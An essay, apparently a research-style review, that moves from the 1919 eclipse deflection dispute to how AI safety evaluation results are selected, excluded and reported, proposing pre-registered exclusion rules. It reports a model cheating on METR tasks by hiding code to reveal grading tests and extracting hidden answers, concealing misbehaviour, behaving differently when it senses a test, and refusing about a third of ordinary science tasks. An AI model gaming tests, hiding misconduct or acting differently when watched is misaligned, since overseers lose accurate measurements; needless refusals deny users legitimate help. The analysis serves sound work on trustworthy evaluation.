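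The team at Herstmonceux did not start out neutral either. The physicist Dennis Sciama had warned in 1969 that published eclipse results might have varied more if the observers had not known what value they were "supposed" to find. By 1979 every astronomer knew the right answer. The team measured all the plates by one procedure, in both coordinates, which left less room for choice than in 1919 but did not make the measurement blind.

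The new result had almost no influence. Kennefick learned of it in 2003, when he went to Cambridge to ask about the plates, and could find no paper that cited it. Stephen Hawking mentioned a re-examination in *A Brief History of Time* (1988), but wrote that it had shown the errors were as large as the effect. Murray and another astronomer, Patrick Wayman, published a correction the following year in a journal with far fewer readers.

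### The statistical reply

Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody reanalyzed the published numbers rather than the plates. They pointed out that Earman and Glymour had compared the scatter of one telescope's results with the uncertainty of the other's average. They then compared each telescope's result with the three predictions. The probability in each cell is the chance of a gap at least that large between the result and the prediction, in either direction, if the prediction is right.

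| Telescope and value used | Full deflection | Half deflection | No deflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobral 4-inch, 1.98 ± 0.18 | 20% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Principe astrographic, 1.61 ± 0.45 | 76% | 10% | under 0.1% |
| Sobral astrographic, 0.95 ± 0.9 | 37% | 93% | 29% |

On these figures, the Sobral astrographic results are compatible with all three possibilities, including no deflection at all, so leaving them out discards no evidence that could help decide between them. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody conclude that the 1919 analysis was sound and that Earman and Glymour's strong claims "are based entirely on methodological error".

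However, the table does not resolve the objection about consistency, because the uncertainty of 0.9 already includes the disputed judgement. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody note that averaging would reduce the Principe uncertainty to about 0.3 if its errors were independent. The same averaging would reduce the Sobral uncertainty, based on sixteen plates, to about 0.2. Earman and Glymour therefore reached a roughly correct comparison of the random errors by an incorrect method.

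The reason for not making that reduction at Sobral is Eddington's 1920 argument that many plates might share an error of scale. The statistics do not strengthen that argument. Readers who accept that the Sobral scale was much less certain than the one at Principe have a good reason to treat the telescopes differently, but the table cannot resolve doubts about Eddington's check plates.

The correction also does not affect several of the 1980 criticisms. The figure of 0.48 has no bearing on whether the astronomers should have allowed other outcomes, or on Eddington's habit of leaving the low result's value out of his later books.

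Nobody seems to have measured the plates again since 2020 or published a detailed reply to Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody. General accounts have become more favourable to the astronomers but still mention the charge of bias. The textbook *Relativity* (2023) still describes the validity of Eddington's observations as disputed, while noting that more recent analysis supports them.

### Being right and deciding well

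Much of this argument confuses the question of whether the astronomers reached the right conclusion with the question of whether they used a sound method. The first question is easier to answer. The half deflection is wrong, and the 4-inch plates were good enough to show it. It is less clear that the plates justified accepting all of general relativity. Treschman (2015) argues that scientists accepted the theory too early and that measurements of light deflection provided enough evidence only by 1928. Kennefick grants that the 1919 results could not have overthrown Newton by themselves.

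The 1979 measurement strengthens the case for the conclusion but is little evidence about the procedure. If Dyson had simply kept whichever telescope agreed with Einstein, he would still have kept the 4-inch and discounted the astrographic, and Harvey's figures would have come out the same. The new measurement therefore cannot show whether Dyson's choice was biased or careful. The physicist Clifford Will, an expert on tests of relativity, comments in Scientific American's *Did Researchers Cook Data from the First Test of General Relativity* that he "would have done the same thing". His opinion carries weight because he is judging the decision on the kind of evidence that Dyson had.

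A fairer test is to ask what Dyson would have done if the results had been reversed, with the sharp 4-inch plates giving the half deflection and the blurred astrographic plates giving the full one. If he was judging by image quality, he would have announced a victory for Newton. This is easy to believe because he was sceptical about relativity, and Kennefick's letters support the defence most strongly on this point. It is harder to be confident about Eddington, whose own two cloudy plates would have agreed with the blurred ones.

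The decision to discount the Sobral astrographic was reasonable given what the astronomers knew in October 1919. They had a physical reason to doubt the telescope, which they had noted before they measured anything, and they had a better instrument at the same site. Their procedure was weaker. Nobody had fixed a standard of image quality or scale that all three telescopes had to meet, so Dyson judged the Greenwich instruments and Eddington judged his own, each knowing which result he was accepting. Competent people may still get the right answer this way, but outsiders have to trust their competence.

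Later researchers could check the 1919 analysis because Greenwich had kept its records. The printed account would not have been enough. For the Sobral astrographic, it gives the measured shifts of only five stars, in declination, so Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody could not rework the fits that used all the stars. But the plates survived, and sixty years later Clements could measure the right ascensions that Dyson's team had skipped. Kennefick used the surviving data sheets and letters to work out who had decided to discount the plates. Earman and Glymour thought Eddington had no better reason to keep the Principe plates than Dyson had to keep the Sobral astrographic ones, but astronomers have not been able to remeasure the Principe plates, which were in the Cambridge observatory in 1920 and have since disappeared.

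## How AI safety evaluation results are left out before they are reported

An AI developer can repeat a test in minutes, changing the model, tasks, prompt or scoring each time, whereas the Greenwich team had a few dozen plates and could take no more until the next eclipse. Vaccaro (2026) writes in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that trying one more configuration takes seconds and costs pennies, and that published papers often omit the configurations researchers abandoned.

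Vaccaro tested AI models for anchoring, the human habit of letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, questions and outlier treatment. Some combinations showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. The experiment was not about safety, but people who run safety evaluations make the same kinds of choices, and they make most of them before there is a score to discard.

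### Choosing what to test

A developer first has to decide which version of a model to test. For example, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Tests on Mythos come closer to showing what the model can do, while tests on Fable show what an ordinary user can get it to do. A developer that published only the Fable results could make the underlying model seem to lack a dangerous skill that it has.

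Anthropic has published both figures for at least one test. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), describes a table in which Fable 5.1 scores 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work done through typed commands. The cybersecurity safeguards had interfered with tasks that involved no hacking. Terminal-Bench measures capability, but the safeguards also complicate safety results because they can pass a request to a fallback model. paddo reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's attack tests ran on the fallback. An evaluator who counted only Fable's own replies would therefore have recorded no successful attacks.

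Sometimes a developer does not test one version of a model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) disclosed that the company had not rerun its safety evaluations on the "pro" setting, which uses extra computation to follow several lines of reasoning at once, and that it considered the results from the ordinary setting strong proxies. That assumption may be reasonable for tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests, but it is riskier for tests of dangerous skills, since extra computation often helps a model solve problems.

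A developer can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. That case concerns capability and popularity, but the same statistical problem applies to safety. If all 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only through random error, the highest score would, on average, be about two standard deviations above the true value. In a test for dangerous skills, a developer has a reason to pick the lowest score instead.

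Developers can also leave out tasks that are faulty, with a wrong answer key or instructions that nobody could follow, or that will not run on their computers. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it left out 23 of the 500 tasks in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified because their solutions would not run on its systems. The model scored 54.6 percent on the remaining 477. OpenAI also gave readers the score with the missing tasks counted as failures, which was 52.1 percent. This was a capability test, not a safety test, and the reason for the omission would have applied to any model.

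An evaluator who looks for faulty tasks only after an unwelcome score is harder to trust. In a test for dangerous skills, faulty tasks that the model passed inflate the score, and those it failed deflate it. A developer who checks only the passes will find real faults and have good reason to remove those tasks, but will end up with a score that is too low.

Developers also replace tasks. OpenAI (2026) revised some of its alignment evaluations, which test a model's conduct, after releasing GPT-6 Astra. On 22 September it added a note to the main text of the system card and put the new results in the appendix. Readers can compare the old and new results, but the new ones are at the back of a long document.

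### Tools, prompts and attempts

A model's score on the same tasks can vary widely with the software around it. Suppose a model completes 60 percent of a set of tasks with the standard setup and 90 percent with a setup adapted to that model.

Both figures are correct. The standard setup gives a fairer comparison with other companies' models, and the adapted one better shows what this model can do with help. In a test of capability, the developer would rather advertise the 90. (The opening of OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, 99.9 percent, without describing the setup.) In a test of hacking skill, the developer would have a reason to prefer the 60, but the 90 would be more relevant to safety because a determined attacker can also adapt the setup.

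The number of attempts also matters. If a model has an 18 percent chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has an 86 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The average success rate per attempt is a fair measure of the model's reliability, but it understates what a patient attacker could achieve. Developers can reasonably limit attempts when each one takes hours of computing, but they should not stop just because the running average looks reassuring.

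### How the scoring method can create a safety result

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is the most detailed study of these choices in safety testing. Gringras tested whether safety scores still hold when a developer wraps a model in a scaffold, software that calls the model several times, gives it tools or splits up its work. He registered his hypotheses and main analysis in advance.

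Gringras tested six models on four safety benchmarks. BBQ looks for social bias, TruthfulQA for common misconceptions, and a third set, combining XSTest and OR-Bench, checks that a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The fourth tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks. Each model answered every question directly and through three scaffolds:

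| Setup | How the model answers | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | One call, no scaffold | 75.9% |
| ReAct | Reasons in steps and may use simple tools | 75.1% |
| Multi-agent | A second copy criticises the answer, and the first may revise it | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | Splits the question into parts, answers each separately, then combines the answers | 68.6% |

Much of the drop in the table's safety scores under map-reduce came from the way the scaffold handled the test. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and map-reduce usually lost the answer options when it split the questions up, so the model calls that handled the pieces were answering a different question. Gringras restored the options in a further test on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 through map-reduce, and 186 through map-reduce with the options restored.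 Across the five models in this part of the study, restoring the options recovered between 40 and 91 percent of the loss for four models and none of it for Llama 4.

He then put matched questions to five models in two formats, once with answer options and once without:

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (safety) | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| BBQ (safety) | 94.3% | 99.2% |
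| TruthfulQA (safety) | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

The format changed which model did best on sycophancy. GPT-5.2 led Opus by 57.1 percent to 42.1 when the models could see the answer options, but Opus led by 75.0 to 60.0 when they could not. A developer could choose a format after seeing these numbers and defend either choice, since multiple choice is easier to score consistently and open-ended questions are closer to real use.

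These gaps reflect differences in scoring strictness as well as format. A simple program matched the multiple-choice answers to a key, whereas another AI model judged the open-ended ones. The samples were also small, with 70 questions for sycophancy and 30 for TruthfulQA. The comparison is good evidence that the whole procedure moves the score by roughly 5 to 20 points, but weak evidence of how much any one part contributes.

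The scoring method can also reverse a finding, even when the answers stay the same. One simple way to detect refusals is to search for telltale phrases. Gringras calculated that using such a keyword search instead of an AI judge would have created, reversed or overstated four of his five exploratory findings. Models in scaffolds tend to write out their reasoning at length, which a keyword search can misclassify as partial compliance with a harmful request.

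He also found two plain mistakes in his own scoring while testing commercial scaffolds. A faulty search pattern had produced a false gap of 48 points, and a missing formatting step had made one score appear to be zero. He noticed both by reading the answers next to their scores. An error that lowered a danger score by four points would attract much less suspicion than a 48-point gap, especially from someone hoping for a low score.

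Even when the scoring is fixed, the choice of analysis can change the direction of a small effect. In his main analysis, adding a critic lowered safety by 0.8 points, which was statistically significant but within the two-point margin he had set in advance for treating two setups as equivalent. When he reanalyzed five of the models under 384 combinations of other choices, 74.2 percent of the combinations showed a significant improvement. He reported both results. If he had published only one, readers could not have known that the effect depended on the choice of analysis.

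Gringras states most of the study's weaknesses himself. He built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models he was testing, though map-reduce still lowers safety by 5.6 points when Opus 4.6 is left out of the results, compared with 7.3 when it is included. He also tested for fairly mild problems, not for deception or knowledge of weapons, so the study doesn't show whether evaluations of those are equally sensitive to format.

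### Deciding which runs count

After the runs are finished, someone has to decide how to treat the unusual ones. In an invented example, a developer requires extra safeguards for a model if it completes a certain kind of cyberattack in at least 20 percent of runs. The evaluators run the test 200 times, and the model succeeds 36 times. In 40 other runs, the testing software crashes. The transcripts also show that 12 of the 36 successes used a shortcut the evaluators consider invalid.

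| Treatment | Successes / runs | Score | Compared with 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count crashes as failures | 36 / 200 | 18% | Below |
| Drop crashes | 36 / 160 | 22.5% | Above |
| Drop crashes, count shortcuts as failures | 24 / 160 | 15% | Below |
| Drop crashes and shortcuts | 24 / 148 | 16.2% | Below |

The arithmetic is right in every row, and an honest evaluator could defend any of them. If the network failed, the crash has nothing to do with the model and the run should be excluded. If the model caused the crash by filling up the computer's memory, it failed the task and the run should count. Excluding crashed runs can also bias the score if the crashes are not random. Long runs have more time to crash, so if the model's best attacks take longest, even 22.5 percent is too low. The best solution is to fix the software and repeat the 40 runs. Until then, taking the 36 successes at face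 value, the true figure for these runs could range from 18 percent, if every crashed run would have failed, to 38 percent, if every one would have succeeded.

Random error makes the comparison even less certain. With this many runs, each score has a standard deviation of about three points, so the 95 percent range around each of the four scores includes the 20 percent threshold. The evaluators could truthfully say that the test was inconclusive, but readers can't tell this from a document that reports only "16.2 percent, below our threshold."

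The order of these steps also matters. Suppose the evaluators dropped the crashes, saw a score of 22.5 percent, and only then looked for shortcuts. The 12 shortcuts may be real, but if the score had been 18 percent, the evaluators might never have looked for them, and nobody would have searched the failed runs for successful attacks that a faulty task had marked as failures.

Whether a shortcut is invalid depends on what the test is for. In a test of hacking skill, a model that finds the answer in a file the testers left accessible by mistake provides little evidence of that skill, but one that breaks in by a route the testers had not thought of provides good evidence, since real attackers do not have to use the intended route.

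### When the model exploits the test

METR (2026) faced this problem on a large scale when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model can complete half the time. The test measures capability, but METR uses it to judge whether a model could automate AI research or escape human control. It uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

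GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use for marking, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR worked out the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
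| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None stated |

Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes the model could not have done the task honestly, while counting it as a success assumes it could. Nobody knows which is true of any given run, so the first and last figures are best read as rough limits. Dropping the runs is not neutral either, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most at this level of ability, which is why the range became so wide.

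The result depends heavily on which rule is used. Transformer notes that under the usual rule, the model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Under the most generous rule, it was far beyond anything the test can measure reliably. METR published all three figures and said it did not consider any of them robust.

METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the general trend in AI progress. The conclusion may well be right, but it was not based on the outside evaluator's own measurement. OpenAI also had the right to review the report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

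Another reason to be careful about dropping such runs is that they may be valuable evidence of how the model behaves, even if they are useless for measuring its skill. METR listed cheating and concealing misbehaviour among the model's undesirable tendencies, so the runs that spoiled the capability score became part of the safety findings.

### Crashes, refusals and runs that look like tests

Faulty runs affect real scores as well as invented ones. According to a comment on the forum thread *tdko's shortform*, METR's time horizon for GPT-5, also a measure of capability, was 137 minutes as scored but could have been 161 minutes, or 18 percent longer, without spurious failures.

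Unreadable answers caused a similar problem for a safety score in Gringras's study. His scoring program could not find an answer in 3.4 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's multiple-choice replies through the ReAct scaffold, compared with 1.0 percent of its direct replies. ReAct lowered Gemini's safety score by 1.6 points if those replies are counted as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points if they are left out. Gringras had decided to count them as unsafe, and he printed the other figure below the table.

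He also listed the responses he dropped. Of 62,808 responses, he removed 625 that were empty, five that the AI judge could not score and 66 in which the stored prompt belonged to another question. The largest group was 2,000 answers on sycophancy that had come from Gemini 2.5 Pro when he had asked for Gemini 3 Pro. Leaving those out was reasonable, but it meant that his sycophancy results had no data for one of the six models. Readers can see this gap because the counts he reported add up.

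Refusals are harder to classify than crashes because models and their safeguards are designed to refuse some tasks. Claude Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long pieces of work, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. It flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology and switched to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. The switch appeared in a separate log, not in the reply, so an evaluator who did not check the log would have attributed Opus 4.8's work to Fable 5.

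The evaluators dealt with this by comparing Fable with other models in two ways. One comparison used only the tasks that Fable had answered entirely by itself, which makes it a cleaner test of Fable but leaves out a large share of the science questions. The other also included tasks that Opus had partly or wholly completed, which shows what a customer would get. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation of the model.

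These were capability tests, in which refusals make a model look worse than it is. In a test for dangerous skills, counting refusals as failures makes the model look safer than it is, because anyone who finds a way past the refusals can use its full ability. Evaluators therefore often want a version that does not refuse. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the final one, presumably for this reason.

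Evaluators must also decide whether to leave out runs in which the model seems to know that it is being tested. In its automated safety audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic checked, among other things, whether the model's internal activity showed it treating the situation as a test and letting that shape a real choice. By cheema's account, 43 percent of the transcripts met that standard, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. Leaving them out would discard nearly half of the audit and bias the rest towards the scenarios that looked least like tests. Keeping them without comment would mix in good behaviour that the model might not show elsewhere.

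### From many scores to a summary

Averaging can hide large effects without removing any data. On the sycophancy questions in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the map-reduce scaffold changed the average score across models by 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant. But Opus 4.6's score worsened by 16.8 points and Llama 4's improved by 18.8.

Averaging across tasks can have the same effect. Suppose the 200 runs in the invented example were ten attempts at each of 20 attacks. The 36 successes could come from three attacks that worked every time and six lucky attempts among the other 17. The average would still be 18 percent, below the threshold, even though the model can reliably carry out three of the attacks.

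An average across several benchmarks also needs weights, and evaluators often weight each benchmark by its number of questions. Gringras's main figures do this, so TruthfulQA, with 817 questions, counts for more than the sycophancy test, with 500. This difference in weight doesn't reflect a judgment that misconceptions are more dangerous than flattery. Gringras advises against using a single combined score to decide whether to release a model, and his estimate of such a score's reliability ranges from 0 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect.

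Mistakes can enter at the last step, when somebody writes the system card, even if nobody has a motive to distort the results. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) published corrections to its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The opening summary had given the risk from misalignment as "low", but the body of the card gave it as "very low". The error made the risk look higher than Anthropic thought it was, so it can hardly have been self-serving. Anthropic also corrected its account of a capability test called BenchCAD, where it had described a grading change that was not yet part of the runs whose scores it published. Outsiders could not have found that error by reading the card.

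The wording of a system card can also leave it unclear how many tests were run. In the card for the 5.1 models, Anthropic writes that Mythos 5.1 beats Claude Opus 5 on "almost all cyber evaluations we report in this system card". Anthropic may have run no others, but the phrase would be equally true if it had run twice as many and left half of them out.

Developers also weigh results against each other in the summary, often in words, as Dyson and colleagues did in 1920. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a biology exercise in which teams worked with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without it, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its next biology threshold.

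Mowshowitz agrees with that decision but complains that readers need to know "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". The complaint is fair, because one result had nearly doubled while another remained low, and without a stated trigger readers can't tell how much weight each carried. A developer who wanted to avoid the threshold could give the most weight to whichever measure had moved least. Nothing in Mowshowitz's account suggests that Anthropic did this, but readers of the card couldn't rule it out.

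### How often results go missing

Nobody outside AI companies knows how often they leave out safety results. To calculate a rate, a researcher would need to know how many tests the companies ran, and usually only the companies have that number. The astronomers of 1919 listed every eclipse exposure, even the blank ones, but AI companies seldom publish an equivalent list.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 100,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks of all kinds. They found that 96.5 percent of the results lacked at least one basic detail that another researcher would need to repeat the test, such as the prompt or the limit on the length of the answer. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders had provided 16.6 percent of these details and the developers none.

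Outside checks are also rare. In the collection, 98.2 percent of the model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 percent limit about half the time. Different settings or selective reporting could explain many of those differences, but too few details are available to tell the two apart.

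Academic papers have similar gaps. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) reviews studies, mostly of capability, that test AI models in fields such as medicine and law. Only 18.4 percent of the full papers gave the date of the test. Of those on models that can reason before answering, 21.2 percent stated whether reasoning was turned on. These figures measure how often papers reported test details, so they cannot show how often papers left out results.

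The documented cases also can't be used to estimate how often results are left out. We know about METR's three time horizons and OpenAI's 23 missing coding tasks because METR and OpenAI published them. Most of the known cases involve capability tests, where developers want high scores. Developers may handle results differently in tests where a high score could delay a product.

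## Writing exclusion rules before the results are known

Readers learn almost nothing from a sentence such as "we excluded invalid runs", because the evaluator can decide what "invalid" means after seeing the scores. An exclusion rule restrains the evaluator only if it is written before the test and specifies which runs to drop, who drops them, how the score changes, how many runs can be dropped and what the report must disclose.

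### What the rule has to settle

The trigger for dropping a run should not depend on the score. A network failure recorded in the system log is a good trigger, but a result that looks implausibly high is not. In *Does System One Transfer?* (2026), a study of AI models for Indonesian regional languages, the researchers sensibly retried requests that failed because of the network or a usage limit, but never reran a model's invalid answer, which would have given the model an extra chance. Even with a neutral trigger, repeating a crashed run is better than dropping it, because crashes may not be random.

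The person who applies an exclusion rule should not know the run's grade. This is easy for crashes, because an engineer can read the system log without opening the model's answer. It is harder for shortcuts, because anyone who reads the transcript of a hacking attempt can see whether it worked. For these, reviewers should at least read every run, including failures, without knowing the total score so far.

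The rule also has to fix the denominator, the number of runs by which the evaluator divides the successes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic gave the model 328 harmful prompts and sampled five responses to each, or 1,640 in all. It reported that four prompts had produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2 percent of prompts, but readers cannot work out the percentage of responses, the figure that matters to someone using the model.

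Evaluators need a limit on exclusions because a test that loses a fifth of its runs has a fault that no exclusion rule can fix. The right limit depends on how rare the danger is. Kaur calculates that an evaluator who sees no harmful output in 520 independent trials can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 0.57 percent. If the evaluator had started 530 trials and dropped ten, and all ten were harmful, the rate across all 530 would be 1.9 percent, more than three times the supposed maximum. Dropping ten trials could therefore overturn the conclusion here, though it would hardly matter in a test with a 20 percent threshold.

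Finally, the evaluator should have to publish the result with and without the exclusions. Readers who disagree with the rule can then see whether it changed the result.

### A model rule

The following rule is for the invented cyberattack test described earlier, in which a developer has to add safeguards if the model succeeds in at least 20 percent of 200 runs.

1. The team drops a run only if (a) the system log shows a fault that the model did not cause, or (b) the model took the answer from material that the testers left exposed by mistake. A crash that the model caused counts as a failure, and a successful attack by a route the testers had not planned counts as a success.
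2. An engineer who cannot see the grades applies (a). Two reviewers who do not know the total apply (b), after reading every run.
3. The team repeats each run dropped under (a), at most twice, with the same task and settings. It repeats no other runs.
4. If more than 10 of the 200 runs are still missing at the end, the test has no valid score. The team repairs it, starts again and reports the abandoned attempt. Until it has a valid score, it treats the model as having reached the threshold.
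5. The report states how many runs the team started, repeated and dropped. It gives the score without the dropped runs, with all of them counted as failures, and with all of them counted as successes. If any of these reaches 20 percent, the developer adds the safeguards.

In the example, 40 of the 200 runs crashed and 12 of the 36 successes used a shortcut. Under the rule, the developer may not stop there and choose between 15 and 22.5 percent, because too many runs are missing. Suppose the team finds from the log that the model caused 10 of the crashes by filling the computer's memory and that the network caused the other 30. The team repeats those 30 runs. Of these, 28 finish and nine succeed. The reviewers then find that eight of the 12 shortcuts used an exposed answer file, while the other four were real break-ins by an unplanned route. They find no mistakes among the failures.

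| Runs | Successes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the first time | 36 | 160 |
| Crashed because of the model | 0 | 10 |
| Finished when repeated | 9 | 28 |
| Dropped for using the exposed file | −8 | −8 |
| Left in the score | 37 | 190 |

The score is 37 out of 190, or 19.5 percent. Ten runs are missing (two that never finished and eight that used the file), which is just within the limit. The score would be 18.5 percent if all ten counted as failures and 23.5 percent if they all counted as successes. The developer therefore has to add the safeguards, even though its main score is below the threshold.

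This outcome is strict and may be wrong, since the model might have failed all ten runs in a sound test. But the developer can avoid the problem by fixing its software and hiding its answer files, and is better placed to do so than anyone else. The rule also does not account for random error. In a test of this size, the 95 percent range extends about 5.6 percentage points either side of the score. A more cautious developer could commit to adding safeguards unless that whole range lay below the threshold.

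A developer could also deposit a rule so loose that it permits any exclusion, such as "the team may exclude runs affected by technical problems", and then truthfully call its exclusions pre-registered. One check is to have two people apply the rule separately to the same logs. If they exclude different runs, the wording is too loose. Writing as much of the rule as possible in code also helps. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) warns that criteria written in ordinary language are easy to reword, so its researchers also registered the exact prompts and the scripts that judged the answers. Their software stopped if the name of the model that answered a request differed from the name of the model they had requested. A check like this could have caught the 2,000 answers in Gringras's scaffolding study that came from the wrong version of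 Gemini.

### Proving when the rule was written

Outsiders need evidence that the rule was written before the results were known. Researchers usually provide it by filing the rule with a public registry such as the Open Science Framework, which keeps each entry unchanged. A plan kept on their own computers is weaker evidence. For *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), a study of housing recommendations by AI models, the researchers saved a written plan in a dated repository before the main runs but never registered it. They admit that readers therefore have to rely on the repository's history, which its owners control, instead of an independent record.

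A safety evaluator may have good reason not to publish the exclusion rule. A rule for a biological weapons test might reveal which laboratory steps the testers consider hardest, and a published task could leak into a model's training data. The evaluator can give the full text to a third party. For hazardous details of this kind, McCaslin and colleagues suggest using a government AI safety or security institute and including a statement from the institute in the developer's report. The developer can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the document that changes if anyone alters a single character. An auditor who later sees the document can recompute the string to confirm that the text is the same. Someone independent still has to read the rule, because a hash does not show whether the rule is any good.

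An early registration date also proves little if the evaluator had already tried the test. A developer could run it twenty ways and register only the most reassuring version. To address this, Vaccaro proposes that researchers disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts they tried and which models they used, and confirm that they have not begun collecting data. She concedes that a dishonest researcher can lie on the form, but argues that a specific false statement on the record is riskier than a vague omission.

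*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) offers a better safeguard where it is possible. Its researchers first tested 14 existing models in 11 configurations. On 25 March 2026 they registered the whole procedure, including the exclusion rules, for models that did not yet exist. They defined which future releases would qualify, and the first to qualify, Grok 4.20, became the main test, so nobody could have tuned the rules to its answers. An AI developer can test its own models before outsiders can, so it would have to deposit its rule before the first test of any version, including unfinished ones.

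### When something unexpected happens

Exclusion rules written in advance cannot anticipate every fault. For his scaffolding study, Gringras registered a set of questions that he believed measured sycophancy, but he later realised that they were factual questions about AI. If he had followed the plan exactly, he would have published a meaningless safety score. He registered an addendum with suitable questions and kept the original ones as a non-safety control.

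Pre-registration allows changes to the plan, provided that the researcher discloses them. The most useful disclosures include what the researcher knew when making the change. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), on a language model tuned for questions about longevity, has a log of changes whose "Seen" column records how much of the study's output the researchers had looked at when they made each change, such as "no outputs" or only the rate at which pilot answers could be read. A reader can trust a change made before any outputs were seen almost as much as the original plan, and treat later changes with more suspicion.

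Changes made after the results are in are sometimes justified too. *Does System One Transfer?* reports that one of its models was found only afterwards not to have trained at all when given 50 examples or fewer. At least 99 percent of its predictions matched those of a version with no training. The paper leaves those points out of the model's learning curve, says that this was decided late, and explains that it changed no conclusion because the model still trailed its rival with 500 examples. *When the harness decides success* (2026) describes a correction made to its analysis after the results had been read. Two hypotheses had come out as "inconclusive" before the correction, and the paper reports both the old verdicts and the new ones.

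An honest log can also show that a researcher did not follow the plan. Gringras registered a second phase of his scaffolding study with fresh questions, but all 600 questions he used came from the first phase, and he did not run the statistical tests he had registered. He says so and presents the results as purely descriptive. Because he registered the plan, readers can compare it with what he did.

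In a safety evaluation, the log needs its own safeguard, because a developer could treat every inconvenient rule as an unforeseen problem. A reasonable safeguard would be to let late changes make the safety verdict stricter but not more lenient. A developer that found a fault that had made the model look dangerous would then have to repeat the test. This would sometimes waste time on a false alarm, but it would prevent the developer from clearing a model by finding a convenient fault after the test.

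### All runs, blind scoring and other analyses

Intention-to-treat analysis is a standard protection against convenient exclusions in medical research. Researchers count every patient in the group they were originally assigned to, even if they stopped taking the drug. Otherwise, a drug that made the sickest patients drop out could look better than it was. The equivalent in an AI evaluation is to count every run the evaluator started, which the model rule requires in two of its three figures.

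But counting every run doesn't settle how to score the failed ones. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether AI models give less medical help to a patient than to a doctor asking about the same case. Gringras scored each answer from 0 to 4 for the harm done by leaving things out, then subtracted the doctor's score from the patient's, so a positive gap means the patient got less help. GPT-5.2 returned some empty answers, nearly all to doctors. When Gringras scored those as 4, the worst possible, the gap was −0.52, and the model appeared to favour patients. When he excluded them, under the rule he had registered, the gap was +0.41, in the same direction as the other five models.

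Excluding the empty answers here seems to show more accurately how the model treats patients and doctors. Almost all the empty answers in the main run came from requests that hit the limit on output length, so they reflect the test's settings more than the model's willingness to help. However, a doctor who gets an empty answer still gets no help, so a study of reliability should count it. Gringras published both numbers, so readers can use whichever fits their question.

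Readers can also tell which of two analyses in the same study came first only because Gringras registered his plan, and the earlier one gave a weaker result. He reports that all six models left out enough to meet his test for systematic omission. Only five met it under the registered analysis, which excluded the empty answers and averaged by scenario. GPT-5.2 did not, with a p-value of 0.08 against the usual cut-off of 0.05.

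Blind scoring protects the grades in a similar way. In the scaffolding study, Gringras removed traces of the scaffold and anything that identified the model from the answers before passing them to the AI judge. Only about a fifth of the answers needed this, because a program scored the rest. An evaluator could likewise remove the model's name and the grade from the logs before anyone decides which runs to drop.

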